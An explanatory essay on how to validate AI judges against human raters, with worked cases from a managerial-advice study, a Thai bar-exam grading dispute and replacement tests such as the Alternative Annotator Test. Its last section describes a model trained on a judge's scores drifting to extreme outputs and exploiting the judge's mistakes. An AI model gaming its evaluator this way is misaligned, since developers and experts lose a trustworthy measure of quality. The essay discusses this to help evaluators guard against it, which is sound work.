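A common mistake is to compare a judge's correlation with the experts' average rating to the experts' correlations with each other. Averaging reduces the noise in individual ratings, which makes the average easier to match than a single expert. Suppose a judge correlates with the mean of sixteen experts at 0.40, while the experts correlate with each other at 0.25. An ordinary expert would correlate with that same mean at 0.46, so the judge does worse than an ordinary expert even though 0.40 is higher than 0.25.

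Even a judge that reaches 0.92 is better than an expert only at predicting the panel's verdict, which may be wrong in cases that one of the experts got right.

### Sixteen managers and one judge

The ceilings help in interpreting a result from *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy*. In this March 2026 study, 16 managers' scores correlated with each other at 0.158 on average, and the judge's scores correlated with the managers' mean at 0.715. The paper concludes that the judge is more consistent with the experts' collective opinion than any single expert is with another. Taken literally, this is wrong, because one pair of managers correlated at 0.88. The conclusion also compares the judge with the managers' mean, but each manager with another individual manager.

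The same formula gives a fairer comparison. If managers correlate with each other at 0.158, the standard deviation of the mean of 16 is √(0.158 + 0.842/16), or about 0.46 of one manager's. A typical manager would then correlate with the mean of the other 15 at about 0.34, and a perfect judge of the shared value would correlate with the mean of all 16 at about 0.87. The judge's 0.715 is about twice the typical manager's 0.34, so its lead is real but much smaller than the gap between 0.715 and 0.158 suggests. The judge would correlate with a single manager at only about 0.33 on average. These are rough estimates, since the study used rank correlations and had only 40 scores from each person, for ten decisions on four criteria.

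The judge was also about a point stricter than the managers, with an average score of 3.53 compared with their 4.58. It came within a point of their mean in 57.5% of cases. The stricter scoring would matter to a company with a fixed cut-off.

The researchers used the judge for a different purpose, to test whether an AI system gives better business advice after a person clarifies an ambiguous task. A judge that is always a point too strict can still be used to measure that. The average score the judge gave for following constraints rose from 3.15 to 4.53 when people had resolved all the ambiguities. On this criterion, the judge's scores correlated with the managers' mean at 0.90, which is reasonable support for the finding, although the correlation is based on ten decisions.

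The paper also reports that clarification made no difference to how actionable the advice was. The evidence for this finding is weaker, since the correlation for actionability was 0.53 and not statistically significant, partly because nearly all the scores were high. A reader who sees only the overall figure of 0.715 might trust both findings equally.

### The Thai bar examination

A good overall figure can also hide a disagreement about the rules. Akarajaradwong and colleagues had three trained bar examiners and 26 AI judges score the same 15 essay answers from five candidates in a mock exam. Everyone worked from the question, the official grading rules, a model answer and the candidate's answer. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.36 for the examiners and 0.77 for the three AI judges studied most closely.

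Most of the examiners' disagreement came from a single question about company law. Some candidates reached the right conclusion without citing the decisive section of the code. The grading rules give a correct answer 0–1 if its reasoning is "unusable" and 7–8 if it is "good", but they don't say which description fits an answer with this omission. These are the scores for the three answers at the centre of the dispute:

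| | Examiner A | Examiner B | Examiner C | Claude 4.6 Opus | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5.4 Pro | GPT-5.4 Nano |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer 1 | 1 | 7 | 8 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Answer 2 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 5.5 | 7 | 1 |
| Answer 3 | 2 | 6 | 6.5 | 5.5 | 6 | 5.5 | 0.5 |

The examiners agreed that the conclusions were correct, and Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro all noticed the missing section every time. The disagreement was over how much to deduct for the omission. Without these three answers, alpha was 0.73 for the examiners and 0.79 for the three AI judges, so the examiners were nearly as consistent as the judges where the rules were clear.

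Of the 26 judges, 22 averaged at least 5 on the three answers, which put them in or near the 6–8 range of examiners B and C. Three averaged between 4.5 and 4.83. Only GPT-5.4 Nano came close to examiner A, but it scored one of the answers 5.5, so no judge consistently reproduced A's reading. The pattern did not depend on the judges' size, price or developer.

"In or near" covers different kinds of scoring. On the first answer, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4 Pro called the reasoning "acceptable", a middle category that none of the examiners chose. Claude Haiku 4.5 gave each of the 15 answers either 3.5 or 7.5, so its middling average of 4.83 doesn't represent a moderate view of the omission.

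Choosing a judge by its agreement with the whole panel would favour the majority's reading further. Across all 15 answers, examiners A and B correlated at 0.61, A and C at 0.43, and B and C at 0.75. If three candidate judges each copied one examiner perfectly, and a developer ranked them by their average correlation with all three examiners, the copy of B would get 0.79, the copy of C 0.73 and the copy of A 0.68. The developer would reject the copy of A even though it is a perfect model of a qualified examiner.

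If the developer used the mean score as the target, the best judge would give each of the three answers about a 5, a score that none of the examiners gave.

The researchers did not choose the 26 judges for agreeing with the examiners, so selection can't explain why the judges leaned towards B and C. The judges may have learned similar habits in training, or the majority's reading may be the more natural one. If the bar council decided that B and C were right, this preference would count in the judges' favour.

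The study is also small. The minority is one examiner, and the dispute centers on three answers to one question. The abstract counts five contested answers, which is every answer to that question in the study, but the main analysis uses only three. The examiners split differently on the other two: A gave one a 0, where B and C gave 4 and 3, and gave the other a 5, where B and C both gave 6. A was the lowest scorer on all five, so some of the gap may be strictness about that question as a whole. B had marked all 50 candidates' answers to it and A only these five, which may have given them different ideas of a typical answer. Nobody regraded the answers later, so it isn't certain that A would hold to the same view.

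### A test for replacing a human rater

*The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a test for developers who want a clear yes or no on whether a judge can take a human's place. The test needs at least three human raters and roughly 50 to 100 items.

The test leaves out one rater at a time and checks, for each item, whether the judge or the omitted rater is closer to the remaining raters. The judge and the omitted rater each get a rate, which is the share of items on which they were closer or tied. Because the judge is cheaper, it also gets an allowance, which Calderon and colleagues set at 10 percentage points against crowd workers and 20 against experts. The judge "wins" against a rater if its rate is significantly above the rater's rate minus the allowance. The judge passes if it wins against at least half of the raters, after a correction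 for running several tests.

A judge can therefore pass while doing somewhat worse than the people it replaces. If it does at least as well as an expert on 70% of items, and the expert does at least as well as the judge on 85%, the judge is 15 points behind but would still win the comparison with that expert, given enough items.

The test also assumes that a judge should predict the pooled label. Calderon and colleagues prove that a judge gets a perfect score on their measure by predicting this label, which is the raters' majority vote if the test counts exact matches and their mean if it uses squared errors.

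The first Thai answer shows what that means in practice. The examiners gave it 1, 7 and 8, and Claude 4.6 Opus gave it 5.5. These are the typical errors (the root of the mean squared difference) against the two examiners who remain:

| Examiner left out | Claude's error | That examiner's error |
|---|---|---|
| A, who gave 1 | 2.1 | 6.5 |
| B, who gave 7 | 3.6 | 4.3 |
| C, who gave 8 | 3.4 | 5.0 |

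Claude beats all three examiners on this answer with a score at least 1.5 points away from each of theirs. It may be a good replacement for one member of a panel whose scores will be averaged, but the result is no evidence that Claude understands the grading rules better than the examiners do.

Calderon and colleagues tried the test on ten datasets with six models, most of them now long outdated. On nine of the datasets, at least one model passed with at least one prompting method. They point out that judges are less likely to pass when the raters disagree a lot, because it is then hard to tell who is closer to the rest. They also propose variants for comparing a judge with a single expert and for respecting minority opinions, so a developer with either aim shouldn't rely on the standard version.

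*AltRA-Test*, a successor from November 2026, works even when different people rated different items. It replaces one human score per item with the judge's score and checks whether the panel's alpha falls by more than a small margin. The default margin allows disagreement to rise by no more than 10%. In the main experiment, 71 of 201 combinations of judge and dataset passed.

One dataset, of small photographs, has known correct answers. On it, eight of the nine setups at least as accurate as the human raters passed the test, and none of the 36 less accurate ones did. So the test works well when raters differ mainly because they make mistakes. But when raters barely agree, a judge that answers at random can pass. In simulations, this began once the humans' alpha fell below 0.1, and the paper recommends using the test only when alpha is at least 0.2. In the product-idea data that Hirota and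 colleagues collected, 13 of the 18 alphas are below 0.2.

Adding the judge raised the panel's agreement in 49 of the 71 passes. This is good if the aim is a reliable pooled label, but a warning sign if the aim is to represent the raters' different views. For the second aim, *AltRA-Test* has a stricter version that also fails judges that raise agreement too much.

### When the judges agree with each other

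Because human scores are expensive, evaluators might use several AI judges instead and trust them when they agree. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues, 2026) tested this approach on 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Three people and five AI judges scored each answer. The table gives the average correlation between individual scorers.

| Criterion | Two judges | A judge and a person | Two people |
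|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.530 | 0.418 | 0.474 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.356 | 0.207 | 0.357 |
| Hallucinations | 0.349 | 0.239 | 0.364 |

On linguistic acceptability, the judges agreed with each other as much as people did, but they agreed with people far less, so the standard they shared was partly different from people's. The gap in agreement was smaller for task quality, where scorers checked whether the answer met verifiable requirements.

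Mukherjee and colleagues class hallucinations (invented facts) as a subjective criterion. But whether a response contains one is usually a matter of fact, so some of that gap may come from what the judges or the people didn't know.

The judges' correlation for task quality rises from 0.418 to 0.519 when they are compared with the mean of the three people instead of with each person separately, which would put it above the 0.474 between two people. The formula for averages predicts this rise. If each person's ratings have a standard deviation of 1 and the three people correlate at 0.474, their mean has a standard deviation of 0.806, and 0.418/0.806 is 0.519. The judges seem to do better than the humans only because the mean is easier to predict than one person's ratings.

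Adding judges helps up to a point. On linguistic acceptability, one judge correlated with the mean of two people at about 0.25, and the average of all five judges correlated at about 0.38. Mukherjee and colleagues estimate that an unlimited number of similar judges would reach about 0.40, just short of the third person's 0.43. The gap is small and the estimate comes from only five models, but the gap illustrates that averaging can't remove an error that all the judges share.

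Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured such shared errors directly, using pairs of responses for which the better one was already known. Their main panel consisted of five small open models with two prompts each, which makes ten judges. The judges' errors had an average correlation of 0.206, so the panel carried as much independent evidence as

10 / (1 + 9 × 0.206) ≈ 3.5

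judges with unrelated errors. Three leading models from different companies were much more accurate, at 91–93%, but their errors correlated at 0.56, and the same formula gives 1.4 for them. Buying judges from three companies therefore added little independence. It could still be the best choice, since the majority vote of those three models was right more often (93.3%) than that of a mixed panel of 11 judges with less similar errors (91.5%).

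Shared errors also make differences between AI systems look more certain than they are. When Hossain and colleagues treated every judge's vote as a separate observation, 79% of simulated comparisons in one category showed a significant difference between two sets of responses. When they counted each pair of responses once, only 52% did. The two methods led to different conclusions in 28% of those comparisons, but in at most 2% of comparisons on mathematics.

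Disagreement among judges can be more informative. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation*, 13 models and three doctoral students labeled texts from 14 political science studies. The models disagreed most about the texts that divided the students. In the studies with more reliable labels, the models' average disagreement was 0.075 when the students were unanimous and 0.250 when they weren't, on a scale from 0 (all models agree) to 0.5 (an even split). Clearer instructions for one study raised the students' alpha from about 0.27 to 0.64, and most of the recent models also agreed with the students more.

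So a developer can use disagreement among cheap judges to find items where the instructions need work, but this method won't find all of them. On the Thai company-law question, the examiners' alpha was −0.34 but the three main judges' was 0.68, so a developer who looked only at those judges would have missed the problem.

### Two systems that swap places

The choice of target can decide which of two AI systems wins a comparison. Suppose a fund wants to buy one of two idea generators. On average, System 1's ideas score 4.5 for novelty and 2.0 for feasibility, and System 2's score 2.5 for novelty and 4.5 for feasibility. All the experts on the panel agree on these scores. Experts A and B give novelty 80% of the weight in their overall verdicts, and expert C gives feasibility 80%.

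| Target | System 1 | System 2 | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert A's or B's verdict | 4.0 | 2.9 | System 1 |
| Expert C's verdict | 2.5 | 4.1 | System 2 |
| Mean of the three experts | 3.5 | 3.3 | System 1 |
| Written rule with equal weights | 3.25 | 3.5 | System 2 |

The fund's official policy is to weigh the two criteria equally, and it has a judge that applies this policy perfectly. To check the judge, the developer compares its scores with the experts' mean on a large sample of ideas. The experts' mean gives novelty 60% of the weight. If novelty and feasibility vary equally and independently across the ideas, the judge's correlation with the mean is

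(0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.4) / (√0.50 × √0.52) ≈ 0.98

Almost any developer would be happy with agreement of 0.98, yet the judge and the panel choose different systems. The agreement was measured on individual ideas, which differ in many ways, so the small difference between the judge's weights and the panel's had little effect on it. That difference matters more when comparing the two systems, because they differ in the very qualities that the judge and the panel weight differently.

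The judge is right if the fund wants to follow its policy, but wrong if the fund wants to know which system its panel would prefer. If the fund wants to make money, neither the judge's answer nor the panel's is reliable until someone finds out how novelty and feasibility relate to profit.

### Matching the target to the use

When a judge assists one expert, for example by sorting proposals with the most promising first, it should usually predict that expert's own standard. It should be tested against new scores from the same expert, with some items scored twice to measure the expert's consistency. In the example with variances of 0.25, 0.55 and 0.20, a correlation of 0.70 with the expert would be impressive, because a judge that knew only the shared value could not get above 0.50. There would still be room for improvement, since the ceiling is 0.89. A high correlation with a panel would be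 weak evidence that a judge suits this use.

For an expert who wants a second opinion, a judge should predict the shared value or, if records exist, the outcome, because a judge that copies the expert will miss whatever the expert misses. Its disagreements with the expert are then the useful part, so low agreement is no reason to reject it.

An institution that makes decisions about other people has to treat similar cases alike and explain its decisions. It should normally use a written standard and check the judge against careful applications of that standard, including at the pass/fail cut-off. If the standard doesn't cover a case, as in the Thai exam, measuring agreement can't supply the missing rule. The bar council would have to decide how many marks to deduct for a missing section, write that down, and have examiners and judges score such answers again. Until then, it could send those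 answers to a human panel and use the average score as a compromise.

To compare AI systems, a developer needs a judge that ranks them correctly. A judge that overvalues something only one system does well can reverse the ranking, even if its agreement with the panel is as high as the fund's 0.98. The developer should therefore have people score outputs from each system and check that the judge gets the differences right both between systems and between single outputs. If the winner changes from one defensible target to another, the developer should report that System 1 suits experts who value novelty and System 2 suits those who value feasibility.

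Training a model on a judge's scores is the hardest test of the judge's target, because training favors whatever raises the score. Suppose the judge perfectly predicts the mean of experts A, B and C, and the model starts with ideas that score 3 for both novelty and feasibility. If the model can trade a point of feasibility for a point of novelty, each trade adds 0.6 to the judge's score and subtracts 0.4, so training continues in that direction until the ideas score 5 for novelty and 1 for feasibility. The judge's score rises from 3.0 to 3.4. Experts A and B's scores rise from 3.0 to 4.2, but expert C's falls from 3.0 to 1.8.

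The judge in this example agreed perfectly with the panel throughout. A real judge also makes mistakes, and the model will learn to exploit those too. The original check can't rule this out, because it used ordinary ideas and the trained model produces extreme ones. Developers need to collect new human scores for the model's outputs during training, and to keep each expert's scores separate so that they notice when one expert's scores start to fall.
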